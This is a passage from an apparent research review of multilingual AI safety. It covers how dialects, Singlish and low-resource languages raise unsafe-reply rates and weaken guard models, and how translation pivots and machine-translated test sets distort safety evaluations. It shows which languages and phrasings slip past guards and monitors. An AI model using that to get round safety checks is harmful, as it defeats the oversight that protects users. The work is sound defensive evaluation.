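The low scores in the middle column don't necessarily mean the translations were wrong. Many models write MSA unless told otherwise, which lowers their chrF scores because the dialect reference uses different words. In a manual check of 100 sentences translated into Egyptian, four models scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 for accuracy. One of them, EuroLLM-9B, scored only 36 for how Egyptian the result was. An Egyptian user would therefore usually get the right content, but in the formal Arabic used in newspapers. The manual check didn't cover Moroccan or Tunisian, where the automatic scores are lowest.

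COMET, the learned metric, generally scored Modern Standard Arabic higher than dialect, even when the researchers had asked for dialect. A developer who used it to check replies could reject good dialect translations.

### The same harmful requests in six varieties

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) measured how dialect affects the safety of the answering model. They collected 8,270 harmful requests from existing datasets, converted them all to Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and had people confirm that each one was harmful. Gemini 3.5 Flash then translated every request into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Because each request exists in all six varieties, differences in the replies should come from the wording rather than the subject.

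The team ran all six versions through three models built for Arabic, and a guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged the replies. For each of 11 kinds of harm, they calculated the share of replies that the guard labelled unsafe or controversial. The average of these 11 shares is the model's unsafe-reply rate, U, which gives rare kinds of harm the same weight as common ones. Dialect Shift is the change in that rate from MSA to a dialect:

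Dialect Shift = U(dialect) − U(MSA)

The table gives each model's unsafe-reply rate, with the Dialect Shift in brackets. Karnak's rate, for example, was 21.5% in MSA and 26.6% in Lebanese, a Dialect Shift of +5.1 percentage points. Because of rounding, a few shifts differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed rates.

| Variety | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 7.4% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
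| Saudi | 6.2% (−1.3) | 12.9% (+1.5) | 24.1% (+2.6) |
| Moroccan | 8.3% (+0.9) | 12.5% (+1.1) | 25.9% (+4.4) |
| Syrian | 6.6% (−0.8) | 12.7% (+1.3) | 25.7% (+4.2) |
| Lebanese | 6.4% (−1.0) | 13.6% (+2.2) | 26.6% (+5.1) |
| Egyptian | 5.8% (−1.6) | 12.9% (+1.5) | 24.8% (+3.3) |

Karnak and Fanar were less safe in dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic on average, while ALLaM's average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Safety depended much more on the model than on the dialect. Even in Modern Standard Arabic, Karnak gave unsafe replies more than twice as often as ALLaM did in any variety.

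Some kinds of harm showed larger changes than the averages. On requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, Karnak's rate rose from 42.9% in MSA to between 50.2% and 59.3% in the dialects, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to an average of 11.4%. ALLaM may have refused more of these requests or understood fewer of them.

Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model, was much safer overall, but its rate of unsafe replies rose from 1.3% in Modern Standard Arabic to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Much of that rise comes from requests about intellectual property, where the rate went from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. That increase alone adds 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points to an average over 11 categories. The overall rise is therefore weak evidence that Qwen handles violence or self-harm less safely in the dialects.

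All of these shifts were measured on prompts that Gemini translated into dialect. Native speakers checked only 120 of the Egyptian translations and none in the other four dialects. If Gemini stayed closer to MSA than real users do, the true shifts may be larger. If it sometimes lost the harmful meaning, some replies were safe only because the translated prompt was no longer harmful.

Guard models also differed widely in how many unsafe replies they caught. Two experts labelled 1,440 of the replies, and Qwen3Guard caught 89.0% of those they considered unsafe. Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4% and PolyGuard 6.7%, although Arabic is one of PolyGuard's 17 supported languages. Dialect can't explain these failures, because 98% of the replies were in Modern Standard Arabic, whatever variety the request was in. A guard can therefore miss most unsafe replies even in the standard variety of a language it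 supports.

The models' outputs are easier to filter in English because they tend to be in MSA, so the filter rarely has to classify text translated from dialect. An English input filter still has to classify translations of dialect prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues didn't test an input filter, with or without translation, so their results show how often a model needs one but not how well it would work.

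A developer could also translate dialect into MSA instead of English before the model answers. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* found that models write MSA better than dialect. With perfect translation, this would lower Karnak's rate from a dialect average of 25.4% to 21.5%, but it would not lower ALLaM's.

### Prompts written by dialect speakers

For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 24,051 prompts, about four-fifths of them harmful, in MSA and in the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. The team then used 70% of the prompts to train a classifier based on MARBERTv2, a model pretrained on about a billion dialectal Arabic tweets. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores on the test set for separating safe prompts from unsafe ones and for identifying the kind of harm.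 The scores are averages over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Variety | Safe or unsafe | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Egyptian | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MSA | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Algerian | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that Moroccan did worst because models' early training includes little North African Arabic, but Algerian is also North African and scored 0.95. The Algerian test was probably easier because its harmless prompts are all about adult content and its harmful ones are all about other subjects, so a classifier could separate them by topic. The Moroccan, MSA and Syrian tests each include both harmful and harmless prompts about self-harm, violence and harassment. Even compared with only those two varieties, Moroccan scored 0.11 lower.

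These scores show what a purpose-built classifier can do, and ready-made guards may do much worse. Four general language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.70 and 0.74 overall, even when given examples. A simple program that looked only at words and short strings of letters scored 0.93. That may mean the prompts are easier to classify than real messages, since the same teams wrote the training and test items and harmful prompts may share telltale words.

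The team also sent 500 of the prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 labelled only 0.2% to 4.6% of the replies unsafe, depending on the model. If those labels are right, an answering model refuses or safely answers nearly every harmful request that a guard misses in translation. However, the rates aren't broken down by dialect, and about half of the dataset is in MSA.

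A larger doubt concerns the judge. A person labelled 242 of the replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zaghouani and colleagues call the low rates conservative because the judge tended to miss unsafe replies.

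Their figures suggest that GPT-5.2 may have missed many unsafe replies. It flagged only 60 of the 3,500 replies from all seven models. If the person's sample came from these replies and included all 60, the 77.7% agreement and κ of 0.44 imply that the person labelled about 33 of the other 182 replies (18%) unsafe. If the sample contained fewer flagged replies, that share would be higher. If 18% of all the replies that GPT-5.2 passed were unsafe, the average unsafe rate would be about 19% instead of 1.7%. The true rate could be much lower if the researchers chose doubtful replies for the person to check, but the published rates are too uncertain to justify a weaker guard for dialect speakers.

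### Singlish and Singapore's other languages

Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien, poses a different problem because a language identifier may label it as English, and the system would then skip translation. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, which contains 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some of the texts come from local web forums, and others were generated to make existing guards fail. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote, and each agreed fairly well with human labellers (κ of 0.68 to 0.72).

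Ordinary translation would have spoiled the test because translators often soften insults or misread local slang. To prevent this, language professionals worked over three rounds to choose or write the best translation of each of 20 Singlish sentences in every target language. GPT-4o mini then translated the full set, given the most similar of these examples for each sentence and an instruction to keep the rudeness and informality. In Malay, the professionals often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones to keep the tone.

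People rated a sample of the translations out of Singlish on a scale of 1 to 5. Chinese averaged 3.83 and Malay 4.09, close to the human-approved examples (4.07 and 4.08). Tamil, which only two people rated, averaged 2.49, and even its human-approved examples averaged only 3.30. Chua and colleagues point out that many Hokkien and Malay loanwords have no direct equivalent in Tamil. These ratings don't show how well a machine would translate Singlish into standard English.

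The team tested 13 guards on the original text in each language. The table gives F1 scores for seven of them.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
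| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Since 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would score 86.7, slightly more than any guard in the table. The low scores are more informative than the high ones, because a score near zero means the guard missed almost all of the harmful texts.

Chua and colleagues conclude that developers should train guards on local language instead of relying only on translation, but they didn't test a pipeline that translates text into English before classifying it. WildGuard would have been a good candidate because it caught little in Tamil but scored 78.9 on the Singlish versions of the same texts, so translation into English might have helped it greatly. The gain would depend on whether the slang survived a second translation, and Tamil speakers had already rated the first one, from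 Singlish into Tamil, poorly.

### Harmless dialect flagged as toxic

A guard can also treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. SalamahBench can't detect this because all its requests are harmful. In Singapore, Chua and colleagues found that most guards flagged "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) as serious self-harm, whereas the team's annotators recognised it as a common expression of frustration. The right label isn't obvious, however. The team's instructions to its labelling models include a similar sentence, about failing exams again, as an example of suicidal thoughts. A translator would also have to choose between these readings, and a literal English translation would make the phrase sound more serious than many speakers intend.

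The best-known early evidence concerns African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two studies from 2019. In one, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In the other, classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets were all biased against the dialect. The training labels were part of the problem. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labeled fewer tweets offensive.

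A newer test suggests that the bias persists in a classifier that developers still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, the English classifier that Bell and colleagues ran on translated posts. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Higher scores don't always cause false alarms. For example, an average that rose from 0.05 to 0.09 would be 1.8 times as high but still far below a typical threshold of 0.5. Ghimire tested only one model, and newer guards may behave differently.

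### Does translation into standard English remove this bias?

Translation could lower a guard's scores on dialect somewhat, because the guard would no longer see the spellings and grammar that raise them. There is no direct evidence for this, because the tests on African American English and Singlish ran the guards on the original text. An English pivot normally wouldn't translate either variety, so a developer would have to add a step that rewrites dialect in standard English.

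Whether that step reduced false alarms would depend on how often it introduced harm. Take the guard from the earlier examples, which flags 95% of harmful English and 5% of harmless English, and suppose that it wrongly flags 9% of harmless messages in the original dialect. If p is again the chance that translation adds harm, translation makes no difference when

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.09

which gives a p of about 0.044. If the translator makes more than about 4% of harmless dialect messages sound harmful, the speakers are worse off than before. This could happen with a word that is friendly between members of a group but insulting from outsiders. Softening has the opposite effect: it would reduce false alarms but also let through real threats and abuse.

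Even if false alarms fell, the remaining errors would be harder to find. A developer can test a guard that reads the original text by giving it the same harmless message in two varieties and comparing the scores. If the text is translated first, the guard may score every English sentence reasonably while the translator consistently mistranslates one group of speakers. Reviewers who check flagged messages would see only the English, so they would lack the information about dialect that led annotators to judge tweets more leniently.

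Giving the guard a dialect label did little to help in Arabic. MARBERTv2 separated safe from unsafe prompts equally well with and without the label, and Llama 3.1's score fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when Zaghouani and colleagues added it. To test whether translation had removed the bias, a developer would need harmless and harmful messages that dialect speakers had written and labelled, along with matching messages in the standard variety. Comparing the final verdicts on the two sets would show whether false alarms had fallen and whether the guard still caught the harmful messages.

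## Can a language model translate for itself?

A language model can translate its own input into English before judging or answering it. This self-translation often makes the model's answers more accurate, but most experiments so far have found little effect on safety. The developer needs no separate translator, so the quality of the translation depends entirely on how well the model reads the language.

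### Where the idea came from

Researchers already knew that using a separate translator to put a test into English often raised a model's score, possibly because the translator had learned from sentence pairs that were not in the model's training data. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by having each model do its own translating. Each model was given four sample translations, translated each test item into English, and then solved the English version, so any improvement had to come from what it had already learned.

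Self-translation raised the average accuracy of all seven models tested, which had 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by 0.3 to 3.5 points across five tasks, including common-sense questions, paraphrase detection and school mathematics. The 30-billion-parameter model gained the most, going from 43.1% to 46.6%. Translations by NLLB-200 raised accuracy more, though their advantage shrank as the models grew. The largest models also gained more from self-translation in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, although the safeguard is meant to cover low-resource languages.

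Later work found that stronger models don't always benefit from translation. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) cites experiments in which advanced models did better with the original text in high-resource languages. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) reports a similar pattern for languages a model has learned well, but still favours translation for low-resource ones. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), English translations helped most models match claims to existing fact-checks, but made Command R+, which had trained on more languages, less accurate. *Beyond English* (2025) got its best results by translating only parts of the prompt. These studies measured accuracy, though, not whether a model refuses a harmful request.

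### Three forms of self-translation

The simplest form of self-translation is an explicit translation step, as in the 2023 experiment. The model writes an English version, and a second step judges or answers it. If the second step receives only the English, it can't recover anything the translation lost.

The second form is English reasoning about input in another language. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they reply. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that these models tend to write the steps in English or Chinese, whatever the user's language. Two of the larger models reasoned in a different language from that of their reply in over 90% of cases. The original message stays in the model's input throughout, so the model can in principle return to a word it first misread.

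In the third form, a guard model reads the original text but explains its verdict in English. An English-speaking reviewer can follow the explanation, but the person whose message was blocked may not be able to.

MrGuard, a guard model based on Llama 3.1 8B, mostly writes its explanations in the prompt's language rather than in English. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) first trained it on explanations in both languages, then rewarded it for using the prompt's language when a prompt contained slang or local references. On Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Hindi prompts, its explanations were in the right language at least 98.8% of the time.

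When the team left out this reward, MrGuard wrote its explanations mostly in English, and its accuracy hardly changed. Its F1 score rose by 0.28 and 0.17 points on two benchmarks and fell by 0.41 on a third. Yang and colleagues kept the reward so that users could read the explanations. Few of the languages they tested are low-resource, so the language of the explanation could matter more for low-resource languages.

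### Does it make models safer?

The toxicity study by Bell and colleagues includes the closest safety equivalent of the 2023 experiment. Llama 3.1 8B translated posts into English itself, and these translations helped it judge posts in most of the lower-resource languages. The advantage across all 17 languages was narrow, and the doubts about the Indian-language data apply here too.

Tam and colleagues compared how reasoning in English affects safety and mathematical ability. They steered four models towards reasoning in a particular language by supplying the first words, such as "Okay" for English. The models then answered maths problems and 2,000 toxic prompts, all translated from English. The table gives the averages.

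| Language of the prompt | Maths problems solved: reasoning in English / in the prompt's language | Unsafe replies: reasoning in English / in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 57.4% / 25.9% | 3.5% / 3.6% |
| Telugu | 70.0% / 46.2% | 0.8% / 1.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% / 75.4% | 4.6% / 3.8% |
| Japanese | 84.9% / 66.3% | 9.9% / 9.5% |
| Russian | 86.7% / 81.6% | 11.5% / 16.1% |
| Chinese | 87.7% / 85.9% | 7.7% / 7.4% |
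| Spanish | 88.0% / 72.5% | 12.3% / 13.3% |

English reasoning more than doubled the number of maths problems solved in Swahili but left the rate of unsafe replies almost unchanged. That rate differed by more than a point only in Russian. The rates in Swahili and Telugu may be low partly because the models didn't understand some prompts. If so, English reasoning could have produced more unsafe replies by improving understanding and fewer by improving refusal, with the two effects cancelling out.

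An experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, makes that explanation less likely. They gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, harmful requests in six languages, including Thai, Nepali and Bengali. They then replaced each model's reasoning with its reasoning for the English version of the same request. This should have corrected any misunderstanding in the reasoning, but the average share of unsafe replies fell only from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma.

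The models sometimes reasoned safely and then replied unsafely. In Bengali, 15.9% of Qwen's replies were unsafe, and about a third of these followed reasoning that a classifier had judged safe. The team's measurements suggest the models drew less on their reasoning when they replied in languages other than English. A developer who checks only the English reasoning would miss some harmful replies.

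Another possibility is that the model has largely settled on its response before it reasons. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that one can strongly predict at the start of a reasoning model's reasoning whether it will refuse, and that later deliberation has limited influence. If so, English reasoning may come too late to help. An explicit translation step might work better, because the model would start from an English request. Translation would be especially useful if, as Oppong and colleagues suggest, models can represent a harmful request without connecting it to refusal.

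The most capable models may gain less from self-translation. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, such as making a payment. The study translated only the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Since a perfect translation would restore the English instruction, the difference in a guard's performance between the English and translated versions shows roughly how much self-translation could help. For the strongest guards, error rates changed by about one percentage point at most. One small guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the instruction was in Amharic.

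The strong guards' result is less reassuring for low-resource languages. Two of the three strongest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, judged only the German, French and Turkish versions. The third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also judged the Swahili and Amharic versions, but it gave identical verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's instruction, so its stability doesn't show that it can read Amharic. The small guards have more room to improve but are probably also worse translators.

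### Shared understanding and shared mistakes

The main argument for self-translation is that the translator and the answering model have the same understanding of the language. This avoids pairing a weak translator with a stronger answering model, which is the most dangerous combination when the translation is used for checking. If the model can act on a request, it is more likely to be able to translate and judge it too, and an upgrade improves both abilities at once.

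*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It compared how well five models translated ten languages into English with how well they solved maths problems in those languages, relative to their best language. The correlation was 0.951, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models were generally better at solving problems in the languages they translated well, but this doesn't show that they understood and translated the same individual messages.

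The main argument against self-translation is that there is no independent check to catch the model's misreadings. In the same study, Qwen3-4B solved 29.3% of the easier problems in Swahili, but 88.0% when the researchers put a correct English translation at the start of its reasoning. In one case, its reasoning described the Swahili as confusing and left out a condition about one bad orange, and its answer was wrong. The model was already reasoning in English, so writing out its misreading as a translation would not have helped.

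Such errors are common in low-resource languages. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to identify why another model, QwQ-32B, got maths problems wrong when it reasoned in English. GPT-4o-mini attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. Reasoning in English still produced more correct answers overall than reasoning in the question's language.

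The written translation may also not reflect what the model acts on. In lower-resource languages, the small models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave harmful answers more often, on average, than they recovered the user's goal, so some of those answers were probably to requests the models couldn't restate correctly. Part of the harm may have come from the web pages they retrieved. The other groups of models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in those languages, so this problem should shrink as models improve.

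Suppose that 1,000 people each send a harmful request to a system that uses a pivot for checking. The translation keeps the harm in 600 of the requests, and the answering model understands 600 of the originals. As before, the guard flags 95% of harmful English and 5% of harmless English, and the answering model complies with 30% of the harmful requests that it understands and the guard misses. The number of harmful requests it complies with then depends on how much the two sets of 600 overlap, and they overlap more when the translation and the answering model fail on the same requests.

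| Errors of the translation and the answering model | Both get the meaning | Only the answering model does | Neither does | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 360 | 240 | 160 | 74 |
| Partly shared | 500 | 100 | 300 | 36 |
| Fully shared | 600 | 0 | 400 | 9 |

With independent errors, for example, the number of harmful answers is

360 × 0.05 × 0.3 + 240 × 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 74

Almost all of these come from the 240 requests that only the answering model understands. If all errors are shared, there are no such requests, and the number falls to nine. Self-translation is probably closest to the middle row, because a model can act on something it has translated badly.

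If the 1,000 messages are instead pleas from people in danger, shared errors do more harm than independent ones. Fully shared errors leave 400 pleas that neither the guard nor the answering model can recognise, compared with 160 when the errors are independent. A better separate translator that kept the meaning of 900 messages and made independent errors would reduce both problems, leaving 25 harmful answers and 40 unrecognised pleas. A developer should therefore prefer a separate translator if it is much more accurate in the language than the answering model. Self-translation makes more sense when the only affordable translator is much worse.

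A developer could also combine the two by using a separate translator only when the model has trouble understanding a message. Asking the model whether it understood works badly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, found that models' reasoning often included doubt about a question, but their answers were still confident. When Kang and Kim prompted Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to report whether they had understood, the resulting decisions about when to translate had a macro-F1 of only about 49 out of 100. Training the models to call a translator when it was likely to help raised this to 78 and 70, respectively.

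Kang and colleagues instead trained a separate detector to spot questions the model misunderstands. Translating only the roughly 20% of questions it flagged raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% achieved by translating every question. Both methods were tested on maths and science questions, where a misreading usually produces a wrong answer that researchers can check. But a misread threat may look like a harmless message, which makes it harder to collect examples for training a detector.

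### When the translator refuses

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to translate harmful text. Bell and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate the posts in their toxicity datasets. It refused roughly a fifth of the Thai posts and up to about 5% of those in eight other languages, including Hindi, Spanish and German. In the remaining eight languages, including Amharic, Tamil and Kannada, it refused about 0.3% or less.

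If Llama refuses to translate a harmful post and the system treats its reply, "I can't help with that," as the translation, the English classifier receives a harmless sentence and lets the post through.

Bell and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a translation dataset to prevent refusals, and refusals fell in every language. People checked a sample of posts in five languages that a program had flagged as refused, and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. With the same English classifier, the AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages. The gains were mostly in high-resource languages, and detection got worse in some low-resource ones after fine-tuning. In most low-resource languages, the model had refused so rarely that removing refusals could hardly improve the results.

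Conventional translation services usually don't refuse to translate unsafe text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) used a guard to identify unsafe examples in its training data and sent those to Google's translation service, because language models often refused them. A live safeguard can't sort messages this way, since it needs the translation to tell which are unsafe. But it could send a message to a conventional translator after a language model has refused to translate it.

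The refusal could also serve as a warning, because it suggests that the model detected something harmful in the original text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the translator refuses 30% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It refuses 30 harmful and 99 harmless messages, so 23% of the refused messages are harmful, compared with 1% of all messages. That is a good reason to check the refused messages more carefully, but not to block them all, since some might come from people quoting a threat to report it. The 70 harmful messages that the translator doesn't refuse would produce no warning.

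In most low-resource languages, refusals from a model like Llama 3.1 8B would be almost useless as a warning. If half of the posts in a dataset were toxic and the model refused only toxic posts, a refusal rate of 0.3% would identify only 0.6% of the toxic posts. The model may refuse so rarely because it doesn't recognise the harm, although the datasets also differ in the kinds of posts they contain.

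The system also has to recognise refusals. The program that Bell and colleagues used was right about every Thai and German refusal that people checked, but only 75% of the Malayalam ones, 70% of the Ukrainian ones and 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones. A developer could instead instruct the translator to return a fixed code whenever it refuses, and test whether it does so reliably. Fine-tuning the translator not to refuse would remove the warning that a refusal gives, so a developer who wants to keep that warning needs a second translator that doesn't refuse.

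## Are these safeguards tested on machine-translated text?

Most of these safeguards are tested on machine-translated text, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A developer who wants to test an English-pivot safeguard in Hausa rarely has Hausa messages with safety labels, so she machine-translates a labelled English test set. The safeguard then translates the Hausa back into English and judges the result. Her score shows how well the safeguard handles English that has been translated into Hausa and back, which may be very different from how well it handles what Hausa speakers write.

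### The same plea by two routes

The table compares one of the mistranslated Arabic tweets with the test item a developer would probably get by starting from the same sentence in English.

| | Test item made from English | Message from a Gulf Arabic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "I want to commit suicide" | The same plea, typed in Gulf Arabic |
| Word for "want" in the Arabic | "urid", the standard verb | "abi", the Gulf verb |
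| English that the guard model reads | "I want to commit suicide" | "My father committed suicide" |

The middle column is a fairly safe prediction, since translation models tend to write Standard Arabic unless told otherwise, and "urid" is one of the most common verbs in Standard Arabic. A model translating from English produces vocabulary it has learned, in standard spelling and complete sentences. Such text is also the easiest for it to translate back into English, whereas people don't choose their words to make translation easy.

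In PolyGuard's experiments, training one guard on translations instead of real conversations improved its results on a translated test but worsened them on mostly human-written tests. This shows that a translated test can favour the wrong system, though the result isn't about pivots, because PolyGuard reads the original text.

Translation can also add clues to a test. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) point out that in languages where adjectives change with gender, the ending of a translated multiple-choice answer can reveal whether it is right. A safety test could have a similar flaw if its harmful items were translated and its harmless ones came from native speakers, because a guard could then separate the two by style without recognising any harm.

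### How close the circle was for X-Guard

X-Guard's evaluation used 500 English responses translated into 132 languages, more than 65,000 items in total. X-Guard's translator was trained on Google Cloud Translation's output. Upadhayay and Behzadan don't say which engine translated the 500 responses, but they say they translated their synthetic data with Google, so they probably used Google for the test too.

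An "uncensored" language model, altered so that it rarely refuses, wrote both the translator's training texts and the test items. A jury of models supplied the labels. No speaker of any of the 132 languages wrote a test item.

Using the same engine to translate both the training data and the test can hide mistakes. Suppose Google translated "hot-wire a car" into Bengali as "warm a car". X-Guard's translator would have learned from Google's Bengali paired with the original English, so it could have learned to translate that Bengali phrase back as "hot-wire a car". If the same mistake occurred in the test, the translator would undo it and the guard would correctly flag the request, which would raise X-Guard's score. But because of the same learned mistranslation, X-Guard might treat a Bengali speaker's question about warming up a car on a cold morning as one about theft.

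Even with these advantages, X-Guard's accuracy was 27 points lower across the 132 languages than in English. Part of that drop may have occurred because Google's translations into the languages it handles less well lost the harmful meaning before X-Guard received the text. X-Guard's accuracy on real messages could therefore be higher or lower than the test figure.

### Why the error can go either way

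The recall formula used earlier can show both effects. Let a be the share of harmful English items that are still harmful after the developer translates them to make the test. Let b be the chance that the safeguard's own translation then preserves the harm. If harm that has been lost can't come back, then

recall on the translated test = abr + (1 − ab)f

where r is again the guard's recall on faithful English and f the share of messages it flags when the harm has vanished. For real messages, the formula has q, the chance that the harm survives a single translation, in place of ab. The test is accurate only if ab happens to equal q. The table uses r = 0.95 and f = 0.05 as before, and the other values are also illustrative.

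| Situation | a | b | q | Recall on the test | Recall on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test items, messages full of slang | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 86% | 59% |
| Badly made test items, messages the translator can read | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 56% | 77% |

The second situation is plausible for low-resource languages because machine translation into them is worse than translation out of them. A developer might then reject a pivot that would have worked tolerably well because it did badly on test items that no speaker would have written.

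Whether a bad translation raises or lowers a score also depends on what the test measures. Suppose a request loses its harmful meaning when the developer translates it, but keeps its "harmful" label. A guard that correctly lets it through gets marked wrong. An answering model that replies helpfully may get marked wrong too, if the judge relies on the original label. But if the translation is so garbled that the model replies with nonsense, many tests would count the reply as safe because it contains nothing dangerous.

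In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a safety dataset in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof, and had a language model judge other models' replies. To avoid counting nonsense as safe, they let the judge label a reply "incidental non-assistance" if it was harmless only because it was incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. They rated such replies as low in safety.

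Under these rules, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.2 out of 100 for handling risk in the African languages and 76.0 in English. For language quality, it scored 8.4 and 74.1. A test that checked only for dangerous content could have rated many of the African-language replies as safe. Speakers had reviewed these prompts, so a model's replies can falsely appear safe even when the prompt is well translated.

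### What the audit of MultiJail found

MultiJail, the benchmark behind the largest study of the safety gap between languages, is supposed to contain no machine translation, since its creators say native speakers translated it. But when Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check the prompts, the raters judged 40 of 945 prompt pairs poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, a total of 11%. The request about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it, and a request about drugging someone's drink had become one about stealing it.

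A good guard probably loses a point on the first of these. The second is still a request about wrongdoing, so a guard might flag it and get the right verdict for the wrong reason. An 11% problem rate therefore doesn't mean 11% of the verdicts are wrong, and the speakers' ratings were only weakly related to how safely the models replied. But three speakers can't establish the rate in Swahili or Javanese, where good translations are harder to get.

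Some of MultiJail's labels were doubtful even in the original English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless, although MultiJail treats every prompt as an attack. One asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, and even a perfect translation would copy that labeling mistake into nine more languages.

### How many points do translation errors cost?

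The best recent estimate comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary exam-style benchmarks. DeepL had translated the science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions from English into other official EU languages. Eight language models answered the questions in English and in translation, and other models marked the translation errors.

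Some of the errors changed the answer. In a Danish question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time, and a Slovenian one turned feet into metres without changing the numbers. To separate such errors from questions that were simply hard, Thellmann and colleagues fitted the model

P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

where σ turns any number into a probability, as in the safety-gap model. T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault of its own, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the dataset and the model.

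A translation error went with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. That figure applies only to questions whose translation had an error. In the version of the analysis that used GPT-5.2 to find errors, 63% of the translated observations had one and the drop was 6.76 points, so the effect on the whole benchmark was roughly

0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

The estimate is a correlation, and it depends on error detection that is far from perfect. GPT-5.2 was the most reliable annotator, but its F1 for locating errors was only 0.55 when compared with professional translators. Many of the errors it marked may have been trivial, in which case the serious ones account for drops of much more than 7 points each.

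These figures don't carry over well to safety tests. A mistranslated exam question usually gets harder, but a mistranslated safety prompt can make a model look better or worse. The figures also cover only official EU languages, which DeepL translates well. Thellmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found machine-translated tests can overstate models' abilities, especially in low-resource languages.

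They also found that removing the estimated effect of translation errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. This is reassuring for someone choosing between chatbots, because all eight had read the same flawed text, but less so for someone choosing between a pivot and a guard that reads the input directly. The flaws don't affect those two equally, because the pivot can undo some of the changes that translation made to the test, while the other guard has to judge the translated text as it stands.

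### Who judges the replies?

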